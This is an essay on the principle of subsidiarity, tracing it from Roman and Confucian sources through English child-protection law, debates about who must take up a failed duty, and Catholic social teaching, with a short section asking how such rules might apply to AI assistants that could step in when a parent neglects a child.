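# Subsidiarity as a rule for when higher or outside bodies, including AI systems, may step in

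## What subsidiarity says and the five questions it has to answer

Subsidiarity is a principle for deciding who should carry out a task when more than one body could do it. It holds that a higher body should act only where a lower one cannot do so adequately, and then in support of the lower one. "Higher" and "lower" are relative terms. A town council is above a family and below a national government, which may itself be below the European Union. Pope Pius XI first stated the principle explicitly in 1931, in a letter on Catholic social teaching, and it has been binding in European Union law since 1993.

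Scholars disagree about much of the rest. In *Subsidiarity* (2025), Andreas Follesdal describes the core of the idea as a rebuttable presumption that a task stays with the more local body until someone shows good reason to move it. Whoever wants to step in must therefore make the case. For example, a council that proposes to take over a village school must justify this, and until it does, the village can keep running the school.

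### Help held in reserve

The word "subsidiarity" comes from the Latin *subsidium*. According to *Subsidiarity & its Enemies* (Endo 2001), *subsidium* first meant something in reserve, particularly reserve troops, then the reinforcements those troops supplied, and only later help in general. The dictionary entry at Perseus, a digital library of classical texts, links it to the *triarii*, the third line of the Roman order of battle. Livy, in his history of Rome, *Ab urbe condita*, describes the triarii waiting on one knee under their standards, spears planted in the ground, while the first two lines fought. If both lines failed, the survivors fell back through the gaps, and the triarii stood up, closed ranks and attacked as the army's last hope. Romans in serious difficulty used to say that matters had come down to the triarii.

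This partly resembles subsidiarity, since the reserve is always present but leaves the fighting to others for as long as they can manage. But once the triarii had closed their ranks, nobody could pass back through them, whereas subsidiarity treats the task as still belonging to the lower body. Roman lawyers also used the word. Under *subsĭdĭārĭus*, Lewis and Short's Latin dictionary lists a legal action by which a ward could claim compensation from the magistrate who had given him an unfit guardian. The ward could use it only when other remedies had proved inadequate.

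Endo calls the notion "double-edged" because it presupposes that someone else is properly in charge and also calls for outside forces to help those in trouble. Theorists call the first side negative subsidiarity, which forbids a higher body to do what a lower one can do for itself, and the second positive subsidiarity, which obliges the higher body to act when the lower one cannot reach certain ends alone. A chapter on the philosophy of the principle, published by E-International Relations, takes both definitions from *Survey Article* (1998), an earlier study by Andreas Follesdal, whose name is also spelled Føllesdal.

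Endo's own version of the positive side is weaker. He writes of the possibility "or even the obligation" of intervention, and the difference matters to the person waiting for help, because a higher body may stand by unless it has a duty to act.

The negative and positive sides of subsidiarity are both much older than the name. Follesdal finds them in Mencius, the Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, who held that people unable to look after themselves should be cared for by their families, then by the community around them, and by the ruler only when the community could not cope. The negative side is that the ruler's taxes must not leave people too poor to carry out their own duties. The positive side is that he must keep granaries for those with no one to turn to, such as orphans and childless old people. Officials under the Song and Ming dynasties faced punishment if they neglected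 the granaries, though Follesdal adds that China's rulers in general took little notice of Mencius.

### Decentralisation, delegation and federalism

Subsidiarity favours decentralisation only on a condition, and when that condition fails it favours moving power up. The Supreme Court of Canada, for example, has asked whether the provinces are unable to deal with a problem before allowing the federal government to legislate on it. *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle* (Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli, 2015) compares this test to subsidiarity and finds that its effect has been to justify more federal power. *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept* (Da Silva and Weinstock) points to a likely reason. Most definitions protect a local body only if it is capable of the task, so if few local bodies can show that they are, tasks will keep moving towards the centre.

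In delegation, the task belongs to the superior, who hands it down and can take it back. The constitutional lawyer N. W. Barber, in *The Limits of Subsidiarity*, describes devolution to regional governments this way. Under subsidiarity, the task starts with the lower body, and the higher one needs a reason to intervene. Under federalism, a constitution divides powers between the centre and the regions and protects each from the other. Subsidiarity can guide that division, but it can also apply where there is no federation.

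Scholars disagree about whether subsidiarity applies outside government. Barber would confine it to the division of public power. He argues that families and firms look after their own and ignore everyone else, which is tolerable only because the state supervises them and helps those who lose out, including children who have no family. In his view, a principle that tries to keep the state out of private life misrepresents this relationship. Da Silva, in *Subsidiarity, States, and Intermediate Groups* (2025), takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that other principles can settle how a state divides its own powers, and that subsidiarity is useful in disputes between the state and bodies such as churches and universities. Da Silva's reading offers more support for extending the principle to machines. But the bodies he discusses have some claim to authority over their members, which a machine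 does not have, so the extension is an analogy on either view.

### A child's care, step by step

Suppose a father in England, the only carer of his six-year-old daughter, has begun to drink heavily and often forgets to feed her. Looking after her is his task. An aunt notices and starts to collect the girl from school and give her dinner. When that is not enough, social workers from the local council visit and offer the father support at home. If things don't improve, the council invites the wider family to meet and make its own plan, and the aunt might offer to take the girl for a few months. If that plan fails too, the council goes to court, and a judge decides whether to order supervision of the family or put the girl in the council's care. Each new helper is further from the child than the last and has more power over her life.

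Any rule for stepping in has to answer five questions that this story raises. What triggers stepping in? Who judges that the trigger has occurred? What must the helper try first? How far may the help go? When does it end?

Under the *Children Act 1989*, an English court may make a care or supervision order only if a child is suffering significant harm or is likely to. The harm must also come from care that falls short of what one could reasonably expect of a parent, or from the child's being beyond parental control. The Transparency Project's guide to the test explains that "significant" means serious enough to justify the state intervening in a family's life. This is a sufficiency test. The court judges whether the lower body, here the family, meets a fixed standard, even if a foster family could do better.

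A comparative test asks whether the higher body would do the task better. Føllesdal's 1998 definition, for example, leaves tasks with the lower unit unless the higher one would be more efficient or effective. This seems reasonable for rubbish collection, but without further limits it would also let the state move children to whichever homes scored best.

A trigger also has to either include or exclude bodies that could do their task but won't. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli raise this problem about Canada, where a test of provincial *inability* gives no clear answer when a province is able but unwilling. The English test for children avoids the problem because it depends on the care the girl receives, not the father's reasons. Some Catholic accounts are stricter. Barber reports the legal scholar Maria Cahill's view that the state should intervene only when the smaller group asks for help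 or is manifestly incapable of functioning. Read literally, that would exclude a sober and competent father who neglected his daughter.

The council may believe the trigger has occurred, but it ordinarily has to convince a court. This separation matters because, as noted in the chapter from E-International Relations, people disagree about what counts as a good reason to centralise power, and the principle means little until someone settles who decides. A body that judges its own case for stepping in will tend to find it strong. Only the council or an "authorised person", such as the charity the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, may bring the matter to court, and an authorised person must consult the council first where practicable.

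Urgency changes who can act and how much proof they need. *Chapter 7 Key facts checklists*, an Oxford University Press summary for law students, states that the police can protect a child when they have cause to believe that she is likely to suffer significant harm unless they act at once. The law also accepts weaker evidence for measures that are easier to undo. A court can make a temporary order if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the test for a full order is met, but the full order requires proof on the balance of probabilities.

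The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* adds to what a council in England must try first. Once the relevant section takes effect, a council will have to offer the parents a "family group decision-making meeting" before it applies for a care or supervision order. If even one parent accepts, the council must hold the meeting before it applies. Relatives and friends can attend, discuss what the child needs and propose their own response to the council's concerns. There is an exception if the council considers that a meeting would not be in the child's best interests, so here the body that wants to step in does judge whether the lighter step is worth taking. The King signed the Act on 29 April 2026, according to Education Hub's *The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* (2026), a government guide for parents, but in June this section still had no start date. SOS Children's Villages' *UN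 Guidelines for the Alternative Care of Children* (2024) also presents removal from the family as a last resort, only after a rigorous assessment in which those concerned take part.

How far the help may go depends on the type of order. A supervision order puts the girl under the council's supervision without placing her in its care. A care order gives the council parental responsibility and allows it to remove her from home. This is substitution, which means doing the lower body's task in its place rather than advising, funding or urging it. Even under a care order, the father keeps his parental responsibility alongside the council's.

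The ending is the least clear-cut part. Under the UN guidelines, removal should be temporary where possible and as short as it can be, which favours hand-back, the return of the task once the reason for stepping in has gone. But the guidelines also include permanence as a goal, because children need stable attachments, and the two aims can conflict. If the father recovers after four years, the girl may by then think of her aunt's house as home. Before making a care order, an English court has to consider the long-term plan for the child, under which she may be returned to a parent, settled with relatives or friends, kept in long-term care, or adopted, in which case there is no hand-back.

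The example also raises an old objection that a presumption in favour of the lower body protects the wrong party when that body is the source of the harm. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli give the case of South Africa, where defenders of apartheid for a long time justified the separate "homelands" by appeal to one tradition of subsidiarity, although the government had created those units and the people assigned to them had not chosen to belong. Their reply is that the principle has to go "all the way down" to the individual, so that deference to a family or a province is justified only as far as it serves the people inside. This seems right, and it fits the child's case. The father comes first because children generally do better with their families than with officials, and his claim weakens as that stops being true of him. But this means subsidiarity cannot work alone, because somebody has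 to say beforehand which interests count and how badly things must go before a higher body may step in.

### Why AI raises the question

A program that only answers typed questions seldom has to decide whether to step in. But an AI system that manages a household's messages and appointments, and can send messages or make calls by itself, will sooner or later come across a case like the hungry girl's, where the responsible person or institution has not acted.

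One answer is simple reversion, which holds that when the assigned helper fails, the duty of aid passes to anyone able to help, with no further conditions. On that view, the system may act because it is able to. Subsidiarity would require the system to find out whether the aunt knows, and whether speaking to the father or calling the council would be enough, before doing anything more. The question is whether such rules give AI systems a more disciplined model of fallback authority, meaning permission to act in someone's place once that person has failed, or whether the rules stop working when the helper is a machine.

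There are two reasons to expect trouble with AI systems. Courts and councils stand above the family in a legal order that can correct them, while an AI system will usually be an outside body that may step in without belonging to the family's chain of authority. Its abilities may also come to exceed those of the father, the aunt and the council combined, and then under a comparative test it would always get the task.

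## The simpler rule: a failed duty passes to whoever can help

Simple reversion is appealing in the case of the hungry girl. She is just as hungry whether or not feeding her was her father's job, and a neighbour who knew she had missed dinner would sound callous if he said it was someone else's responsibility. The rule also has serious philosophical support, the best of it from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who argues that a duty like the father's is part of a duty that everyone shares.

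### Why the duty survives the failure

Most people think they owe some things to everybody, such as not injuring them, and further things to particular people, such as their children, patients or fellow citizens. Philosophers call these general and special duties. Goodin (1988), in *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, treats special duties as general ones that a community has shared out. He imagines a swimmer in trouble off a beach where hundreds of people are watching. Nobody is obviously the closest or the strongest, and if they all went in, they would get in one another's way and several might drown. So the community appoints a lifeguard. The duty to save swimmers, which everyone had, now falls on her in particular because she was appointed, even if someone else on the beach swims better.

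Goodin gives several reasons for dividing duties this way. People work better when they specialise, and nobody can keep the details of many cases in mind at once. Some processes, including a child's development, may also depend on each person having a particular champion. A hospital therefore gives each patient a doctor, instead of having every doctor divide her time equally among all patients.

If this is what a special duty is, its failure cannot cancel the general duty it is based on. In Goodin's view, when a person's protector will not or cannot act, that person becomes the "residual responsibility" of everyone. He compares this to a patient left off every doctor's list by a clerical error, who becomes the responsibility of all the hospital's doctors. The reason for the failure does not matter, so others become responsible for a girl whether her father is too sick to care for her or is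 sober but neglects her. The rule therefore also covers a body that could do its task but won't, a case that caused trouble for the Canadian test of provincial inability.

But Goodin does not conclude that anyone who can help may take over. Unless the lifeguard is clearly and grossly incompetent, he thinks bystanders should get out of her way, and he leaves the question of replacing her to another forum. He also thinks the residual duty belongs to the group, so a refugee whom no state protects has a claim on the states of the world together, but not on any one of them. Simple reversion keeps Goodin's premise but drops these qualifications.

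In *Mediating Duties* (1988), which the blog Knowledge Should Be Free summarised in 2021, the philosopher Henry Shue gives a reason to think that the qualifications matter. Shue argues that every child has a right to food, but not every adult can have a duty to feed every child, because most adults could not afford it. Someone has to divide up the work, and individual contributions achieve little unless someone coordinates them. He therefore wants institutions to mediate between the people who hold the right and the many who share the duty.

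Part of this supports reversion, since an institution that only carries out other people's duties can collapse without ending them. But the duty then returns to people who needed the institution in the first place. If a city's food-aid office closes, a resident can feed a neighbour but not the whole city, and she may help most by getting the office reopened. Goodin similarly thinks that when others default, one of our more important duties is to organise political action so that the whole community does its part. Otherwise, his view would imply that well-off Swedes should send all their food to starving people abroad, since they know the welfare state would feed their own children.

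### Six children and three rescuers

Reversion puts the extra burden on people who have already done their part. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, describes a case in which six children are drowning and three adults, Ruth, Sam and Tom, are on the shore. Each adult can easily save two children, and none can save more than three. A fair division is two each. Suppose Tom walks away. Ruth and Sam save two children each, and two are still in the water. Must they both go back?

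Philosophers call this the problem of taking up the slack. The numbers below are for two rules, one that lets people stop at their fair share and one that requires them to do all they can.

| Adults who do nothing | Children saved if the others stop at a fair share | Children saved if the others do all they can |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |

In general, suppose there are N children and R adults, of whom d default, and each adult can save at most c children. Under the fair-share rule, the remaining adults save (R − d) × N/R children. Under reversion, they save (R − d) × c, or all N if that is fewer. So reversion makes up for defaults only until the remaining adults reach their limit. If Sam leaves as well, three children drown even if Ruth saves as many as she can.

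Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, call the thinking behind the last column the "makes-no-difference view". On this view, Ruth's duty is the same whether Tom walked off or a fallen tree blocked his way, because the children need her just as much. People who do not judge acts by their results alone can hold this view too. They need only accept that we must rescue others when the burden on us is reasonable, and that the burden of a third rescue is still reasonable.

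In a 2000 book, Liam Murphy denies that other people's failures can add to Ruth's burden in this way. As Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain, he thinks the duty to help belongs to the group, and each member owes only what would be a fair share if everyone complied. Ruth's share therefore stays at two children after Tom leaves. Murphy accepts that some one-off emergencies may be exceptions, so his view need not allow Ruth to let the last two children drown, but he would apply the limit to recurring emergencies.

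*Fair shares and others' responsibilities* (2008), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, argues against Murphy that the children should not have to suffer for other people's failings either, and that they have far more to lose.

In *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share* (2019), Zofia Stemplowska challenges Murphy's view by asking when people's shares become fixed, since any choice of moment looks arbitrary. She also considers a pond with ten drowning children and ten adults, where one adult saves all the children without sacrificing anything. If shares were fixed, the other nine adults would each still owe a rescue, with nobody left to rescue. If Murphy answers that their duties have lapsed, he accepts that what people owe depends on what remains to be done, and then Tom's departure can raise Ruth's share. Murphy could consistently reply that other people's help can lower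 a person's share but their failure to help cannot raise it. But he would need a reason to keep that limit when a child's life is at stake, and fairness among the rescuers seems too weak.

The political theorist David Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, raises the same problem about fishing quotas and emissions targets as well as rescues. His answer in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* is more moderate than Murphy's. When several people could perform a rescue, the duty falls on them together, and they must first settle who does what. Once they have divided the task fairly, justice requires each to do their fair share and no more. Miller compares two people who borrow a friend's car and accidentally damage it. Each owes half the repair cost. If one refuses to pay, the other may have good reason to cover the whole bill, but justice does not require it.

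So justice does not require Ruth and Sam to make Tom's two rescues. Miller still thinks that someone in Ruth's position will often have a humanitarian duty to go back in, and would be at fault if she didn't. But because that duty is not one of justice, a bystander who cannot swim generally may not pressure her to fulfil it, though he may put reasonable pressure on Tom, for instance by threatening to throw his expensive camera into the sea. If a child drowns, Tom has wronged that child, but Ruth has not. Miller argues that Tom, unlike a fallen tree, is a moral agent under the same duty as everyone else. If Ruth had owed justice to all six children from the start, any child she failed to reach could blame her as much as Tom, which Miller finds repugnant.

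On Miller's view, though, the strength of a child's claim to be rescued seems to depend on why another rescuer doesn't help, which would be strange from the child's point of view. Miller allows that a fair division depends on what people can do, so a rescuer with a strong fear of drowning may owe less and a strong swimmer more. If Tom could not swim, then, Ruth would seem to owe a third rescue as a matter of justice, but if he could not be bothered, she would owe it only out of humanity.

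Anja Karnein avoids the problem by separating what Ruth owes the children from what the three adults owe one another. She agrees that the extra work is unfair to Ruth. But as Finley reads her, this unfairness counts against Tom, not against Ruth's duty to go back. It matters, for example, in deciding how much compensation Tom owes those who did his share.

Stemplowska goes further and argues that others may enforce the extra duty. In cases of dire need, she puts an effective rescue ahead of a fair one. If it would be reasonable to ask Ruth for a third rescue when Tom was ill, it is still reasonable when he is lazy. She points out that no decent person would refuse to help orphans because a murderer, rather than a disease, had killed their parents. Her own subject is states that refuse to take in refugees. Applied to Ruth and Tom, her conclusion is that even Tom may force Ruth back into the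 water, provided that he will not go himself and nothing else would save the child. He would wrong her and owe her compensation for both the extra rescue and the coercion, but she would have no right to resist, because of what she owes the child.

Stemplowska limits this to cases of dire need. She doubts that a lecturer has to mark the exams a colleague has neglected, or that parents must do one another's share of tidying up after a school event. This limit seems right, but it already adds a condition to simple reversion.

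Miller and Stemplowska agree that Ruth may go back and that she should, at least where the burden on her is reasonable. They disagree about who has to carry a burden, which is a separate question from who may exercise power. Ruth takes nothing away from Tom by rescuing "his" children, and the children have no reason to object. The same is largely true of giving the hungry girl dinner. But taking her to live somewhere else overrides her father and perhaps her own wishes, and a duty to help her does not by itself give anyone the authority to do that.

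### Does reversion reward the defaulter?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen worried that if everyone knew of a duty to take up the slack, people would be tempted to do less than their share. In a passage Finley quotes, Cohen says that even a person inclined to contribute could infer that "those with tenderer consciences than himself would make good the deficiency".

Finley replies that "expect" has two meanings here. Tom may expect Ruth and Sam to save his two children, meaning he predicts it, but everyone is still entitled to expect those rescues *of him*. His share remains his even after other people have done it, so he wrongs both the children he abandoned and the rescuers he left with his work.

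Blame is harder to assign when several people fail to do their part. Suppose Sam leaves too, and Ruth saves three children. Sam can argue that his leaving added nothing to her burden, because if he had stayed and only Tom had left, he and Ruth would have saved three each. Tom can say the same. Finley answers that each of them was unwilling to do his part, and that their refusals together were enough to leave Ruth with the third rescue. He compares them to two people who each hold one ingredient of an antidote, neither of which works alone. If both refuse to hand theirs over, both are responsible for the death, but if one offers hers and begs the other to do the same, only the one who refuses is responsible.

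This meets the charge that reversion excuses defaulters, but Finley admits that he does not address the psychology of temptation. He also gives an example in which blame was not enough to bring in the missing help. In 2013 a vessel carrying around 500 migrants sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa, and more than 300 of them died. Italy's navy then began a rescue programme, Mare Nostrum, to which Finley attributes some 200,000 rescues in the year it ran. Italy asked the rest of the European Union to help with the cost. The EU's border agency replaced the programme with another, Triton, which critics said put border control ahead of rescue. Italy was able to help and did so, but it could not make the others do as much. A reversion theorist therefore needs some way to charge the defaulter. Miller and Stemplowska both allow the rescuer to claim compensation, but somebody has to hear the claim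 and enforce it.

### Too many rescuers, or none

If a failed duty passes to everyone who can help, they may all act at once, which Goodin's community appoints a lifeguard to prevent. Or nobody may help. *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights* (Miller, 2007) cites studies in which people were less likely to help in an emergency, such as a person collapsing in the street, when more potential rescuers were present. Miller suggests that each bystander takes the others' inaction as a sign that nothing is seriously wrong, or that nobody expects them to act. Nobody in particular would be to blame if the victim died.

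A defender of reversion can reply that a duty to help is a duty to help effectively. Someone who sees ten people already swimming out does no good by joining them. Rescuers can also organise themselves. In one of Miller's examples, two people take an oar each and a third pushes the boat into the water, all without speaking. But they need to be able to see one another to do this. Where responsibility is diffuse, Miller proposes either an authority that assigns tasks, such as a police officer who tells the bystanders what to do, or a shared norm that picks out one person to take the lead. Either would work, and would supply an ordering that simple reversion lacks.

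AI systems could make the problem worse. Suppose the girl's aunt, her teacher and a neighbour each use an AI assistant, and each assistant comes across a message about missed meals. All three systems can contact the council, but none can see what the others have done. The council might get three reports, or none if the designers of each system had told it to assume that somebody closer to the child would call.

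### What the rule leaves open

Of the five questions that any rule for stepping in must answer, simple reversion does best on the trigger, which is failure for any reason. But it doesn't specify how much failure is enough, whether one missed dinner or a month of them. It also leaves each potential helper to judge whether the father has failed. If the aunt, the teacher and the neighbour disagree, the most easily alarmed will act first, even if the other two are right.

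"Anyone able to help" covers both the aunt next door and a stranger with a spare room, and the rule does not rank them. It doesn't rank the means either, since cooking the girl a meal and taking her away would both relieve her hunger. Yet people usually start with the assigned helper, even in emergencies that last only minutes. In Miller's example, a man notices a struggling swimmer and alerts the lifeguard, who says he will help after his beer and sandwich. The man dives in himself only when it is clear that the lifeguard won't act in time. Miller adds that a third person on the beach, who can't swim but is strong enough to coerce either man, must try to force the lifeguard to act before turning to the other man.

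A rescue from drowning ends when the child is on the sand, but neglect can go on for years, and it is much less clear when the helper has finished. If the aunt takes the girl in and the father later recovers, he can look after his daughter again, but the aunt still can too, and simple reversion required only that she be able to.

### Can reversion borrow the missing conditions?

A reversion theorist can add conditions without giving up Goodin's premise. In a talk to the Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium, Goodin argues that we have a general duty to let others do their duty, and that we owe it mainly to the people those others are supposed to serve. On this view, bystanders should stay out of the lifeguard's way for the swimmer's sake, not the lifeguard's.

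Other conditions follow from the same concern. If volunteers would obstruct one another, the community should name a second lifeguard in advance, and Goodin calls for back-up duties that specify who must act next if the first person fails. People can also agree to reversion. Miller mentions groups whose members undertake to cover one another's debts, so a creditor can claim from any of them. A helper who acts for the sake of the person in need has reason to choose the least damaging means and to stop when the need ends.

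With all these conditions, the aunt, the council and the court might act in the same order and within the same limits as under subsidiarity. The two rules would still differ over why the father comes first. For Goodin, an assignment of duties is an administrative device, and changing it is "always a live issue", so the father keeps his place only while this is good for his daughter. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli take a similar position, insisting that subsidiarity must serve individuals "all the way down", and their principle may differ little from a reversion rule with enough conditions. A version of subsidiarity that values the independence of families and towns for its own sake differs more clearly, because it would leave a task with a body that did it adequately even if reassigning the task would bring somewhat better results.

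The rules also differ over whether to help the father. In the Stockholm talk, Goodin denies that we have any general duty to help others do their duty. Positive subsidiarity calls for a higher body to give this kind of help, which is why the council offers the father support at home before it tries to replace him. A reversion theorist could answer that councils have a special duty to support families, or that supporting the father is often the surest way to get the girl fed. In 1988 Goodin wanted others to assist or reconstitute states that could not cope. But if the support is justified only by its results for the girl, that justification ends once something else works better. Under the simpler rule, an aunt or an AI system that could feed the girl sooner without the father would have no reason to help him cook.

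## Catholic teaching: help without absorption, from 1931 to 2026

Goodin treats the father's duty to his daughter as an arrangement that the community made and may change. Catholic teaching gives the father a stronger claim. It holds that families, trade unions and parishes have their own tasks, and that a higher body commits an injustice when it takes over what they can do for themselves, even if it does the work well. Popes have developed the idea mainly in encyclicals, long public letters titled after their opening words in Latin. The letters offer guidance to lawmakers, so they contain reasons and limits but hardly any procedure.

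### 1931: between the free market and the total state

Pius XI wrote *Quadragesimo Anno* ("in the fortieth year") forty years after Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers. Unemployment was high at the time, and Mussolini governed Italy. Pius argues that "individualism" had nearly destroyed the guilds and other associations that once organised much of social life, leaving only individuals and the state. The state had to take on the associations' work and could not cope. In his account, the state grew too large partly because these smaller bodies had collapsed, so reviving them would help the state as well.

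Pius XI states the rule in paragraph 79. He concedes that conditions have changed, and that only large associations can now do many things that small ones used to do. But he writes that a community does serious wrong if it takes over what individuals could achieve through their own efforts, and that it is also unjust to assign to a "greater and higher association" what smaller ones can do. His reason is that social activity exists to help the members of society and should "never destroy and absorb them".

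The word "can" makes this a sufficiency test. If a union runs a sickness fund for its members, a ministry may not take it over just because the ministry would run it more cheaply. But Pius does not say in paragraph 79 how well the union has to run the fund, so it is unclear whether a fund that pays every claim six months late, and is arguably still doing the job, is good enough.

In paragraph 80, Pius says the state should let smaller groups handle less important matters, which would otherwise scatter its efforts, and concentrate on what it alone can do: "directing, watching, urging, restraining". Watching leaves a group free, urging puts pressure on it and restraining stops it from doing something. Pius allows each of the four only as far as the situation requires, and none of them means doing the smaller body's work. Without taking over the girl's care, a council could keep an eye on the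 father, press him to stop drinking and forbid him to leave her alone at night.

Pius denies that free competition can direct economic life, and he wants public authority to protect a just social order. He also complains that a few people, often managers of other people's money, controlled credit so completely that nobody could "breathe against their will", and that they had reduced the state to a slave. So even in 1931 the threat to smaller bodies came from private power as well as from governments.

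Pius XI is more guarded about Fascist Italy's new labour system, which he describes without naming the country. The state recognised one syndicate for the workers or employers in each trade, and only that syndicate could negotiate labour agreements. Everyone in the trade had to pay dues to it, and strikes were illegal. Pius grants that the system had advantages, but he reports a fear that the state was "substituting itself for free activity" when it should only have been giving necessary help. Substitution is an abuse here, but if only large bodies can now do certain things, they must sometimes take over from small ones, and Pius does not explain on what terms.

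### The "substitute function"

John Paul II (1991) wrote *Centesimus Annus* a hundred years after Leo XIII and shortly after communist governments had fallen across eastern Europe. In paragraph 48, on the state's role in the economy, he puts the main responsibility on individuals and associations. The state has a duty to support them by creating conditions in which businesses can offer jobs, encouraging business where there is too little of it, and helping in a crisis. It may also intervene when a monopoly holds back development.

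He says only after this that the state can exercise a "substitute function", which means doing the work itself, and he attaches several conditions. The circumstances must be exceptional. The part of society concerned must be too weak for the task or just getting started. Urgent reasons affecting the common good, roughly the conditions that let everyone in a society flourish, must justify the intervention. And the intervention must be as brief as possible, to avoid permanently taking away functions that properly belong to society and to keep the state from growing at the expense of freedom.

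Suppose a country has just left communism and has no private bank able to lend to farmers. The state could lend to them itself, but it would have to withdraw as banks became able to lend. The banks have barely opened, so they have not failed. John Paul's condition for intervention therefore covers more than failure, and it does not imply blame.

He also writes that the state *has a duty* to support business but *can* substitute for it, so only the lighter form of help is required. As with Endo's cautious wording, permission alone seems too weak when nobody else can do an urgent task.

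John Paul II thought that many welfare states had forgotten these limits. He argued that when the state intervenes directly and takes responsibility away from society, it wastes people's energies, and public agencies multiply and spend more. He added that the people closest to those in need usually understand them best, and that some people in need, such as refugees, the sick and those addicted to drugs, need companionship as well as material care. These claims are partly empirical, but he offered no figures for them. The claim about closeness is plausible as a general rule, but the hungry girl's father is closer to her than anyone, and a teacher who sees her six hours a day may understand her needs better than he does.

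The Vatican's *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* (2004) restates the conditions in paragraphs 185 to 188. Higher bodies owe lower ones support, so the state must not crowd them out. The state may step in where civil society cannot start initiatives by itself. But this "institutional substitution" must stop as soon as it is no longer absolutely necessary, because only an exceptional situation justified it.

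The Compendium's second kind of case is serious inequality or injustice that only public authority can put right, which goes further than the 1991 text. If a few families own nearly all the farmland in a region, the villages around them have not failed at any task of their own. The injustice may have lasted for generations, so the situation is exceptional only in being very bad. It is also unclear what hand-back would mean, since no village had the task of distributing land before the government took it on.

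Paragraph 187 of the Compendium bears on the disagreement with Goodin, who denied any general duty to help others do their duties. The Compendium requires higher authorities to give individuals and groups this help, because every person, family and association has "something original to offer" to the community. A council would therefore have a reason to support the father even if it could get the girl fed sooner another way, though that reason could give way if supporting him left her hungry.

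### Why subsidiarity needs solidarity

A state could satisfy the ban on absorption by doing nothing for anybody. *Caritas in Veritate* (Benedict XVI, 2009) tries to rule this out by tying subsidiarity to solidarity, the commitment people have to one another's good. Benedict writes that subsidiarity without solidarity turns into "social privatism", in which people look after only their own affairs. He adds that solidarity needs subsidiarity too, because otherwise it turns into assistance that demeans the people who receive it.

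Benedict defines subsidiarity as help for people who cannot accomplish something alone, and says that this help must always aim at their emancipation. This demands more than keeping the help brief. If a state ran a failing cooperative for six months and left on time without training the members, they would be no better able to run it than before, and by Benedict's standard the help would be poor.

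His main example is foreign aid, which he says can trap people in dependence even when donors mean well. He wants donors to work with local businesses and civil society as well as governments. He also argues that poor countries mainly need rich countries to let their products into international markets. Rich countries can do this by removing barriers they created themselves, without taking over anything in the countries they are helping.

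Benedict XVI also calls for a world political authority with the power to make states comply with its decisions. He wants this authority to be regulated by law and to observe subsidiarity, and he warns that global power without several layers could become tyrannical. John XXIII took a similar view in 1963. He argued that a universal authority should not take over the functions of states, but should create conditions in which states, citizens and the groups between them can carry out their own tasks more securely (quoted in Hittinger, 2002, *Social Pluralism and Subsidiarity in Catholic Social Doctrine*).

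According to Church Life Journal's *Charity in Truth*, Benedict made an important change by presenting subsidiarity as a form of charity. Earlier teaching had placed it under justice, where it marked the limits of each level's responsibility. Charity better explains why a higher body should want to help. But it is less useful for settling disputes over who may do what, because a person can take over a neighbour's affairs out of love.

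### Three readings of the same texts

After Benedict's letter, Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, joked that Catholics who like the word "subsidiarity" are often uneasy with "solidarity", unless it refers to the Polish labour movement. Catholics are divided, especially in the United States, over whether subsidiarity mainly restrains the state or mainly obliges it to act.

Free-market readers treat subsidiarity as a limit on the state. The article *Subsidiarity, Society, and Entitlements* allows a higher body to take over a lower one's functions only after a systemic failure, and only while it can do the job more effectively. This combines the two kinds of test, failure and comparison. The awkward result is that a recovered family or town would not get its task back until it could outperform its helper, whereas Pius asked only whether it could do the task.

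Crisis Magazine's *Private Charity Versus Government Welfare* applies the same outlook to help from any source, including relatives and the Church. It argues that help should normally enable people to support themselves again, and cites the tens of millions of Americans on food stamps as an example of dependency that has gone on too long. John Paul's criticism of the welfare state supports this reading. But the popes object to taking a function from people who can perform it. Some people, such as a man with advanced dementia, will never support themselves again, and nothing in the texts suggests that his family should lose the help it receives for that reason.

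Other readers put the duty to act first. *Catholic Social Thought (CST) and Subsidiarity*, from the Jesuit Social Research Institute (JSRI) in New Orleans, argues that people have wrongly used the principle to defend welfare cuts and block grants, which are lump sums the federal government gives to states to spend largely as they choose. Another JSRI article (2013) says larger bodies have a responsibility to act when smaller ones "cannot or will not" cope with a problem.

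The words "will not" cover bodies that are able but unwilling to act, which the Canadian test left in doubt. They also go beyond the papal texts, in which Pius speaks of what smaller bodies *can* do, John Paul of those that are too weak, and Benedict of people who are unable. The addition is still reasonable, since a principle meant to serve people should protect a girl whose father can feed her but will not. But it makes the condition for stepping in much easier to meet, because a higher body can describe almost any disagreement with a lower one as unwillingness.

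The entry on subsidiarity in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* suggests why both camps can find support in Catholic teaching. It describes that teaching as pragmatic, directed against either state control or an unregulated market, depending on which is doing more damage at the time. This fits the history fairly well. Pius attacked both at once, while John Paul criticised the welfare state just after communism had collapsed. If that were the whole story, however, people would have to decide on other grounds which danger was greater before they could apply the principle.

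Russell Hittinger, a scholar of Catholic social thought, thinks both camps start in the wrong place. He bases his reading on the Latin word *munus*, which means a duty, a gift or a service, and which translators usually render as "function". In Hittinger's account, Pius XI held that families, churches, corporations and the state each have their own *munus*, and that their rights exist to protect it. He cites a count that found the word "right" more than 400 times in some thirty of the pope's encyclicals. In 93 per cent of cases, the right belongs to someone other than the state.

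He concludes that subsidiarity requires the "proper level" for a task rather than the lowest possible one, and that size and distance do not decide which level is proper. A body that receives help is not necessarily deficient. Families normally rely on roads, courts and hospitals because no family could provide everything its members need. When a family does fall apart and another power has to intervene, the intervention must aim to restore the family's function. *Subsidiarity and Social Pluralism*, a chapter that takes the same view, calls this a principle of "non-absorption", a term it borrows from Hittinger.

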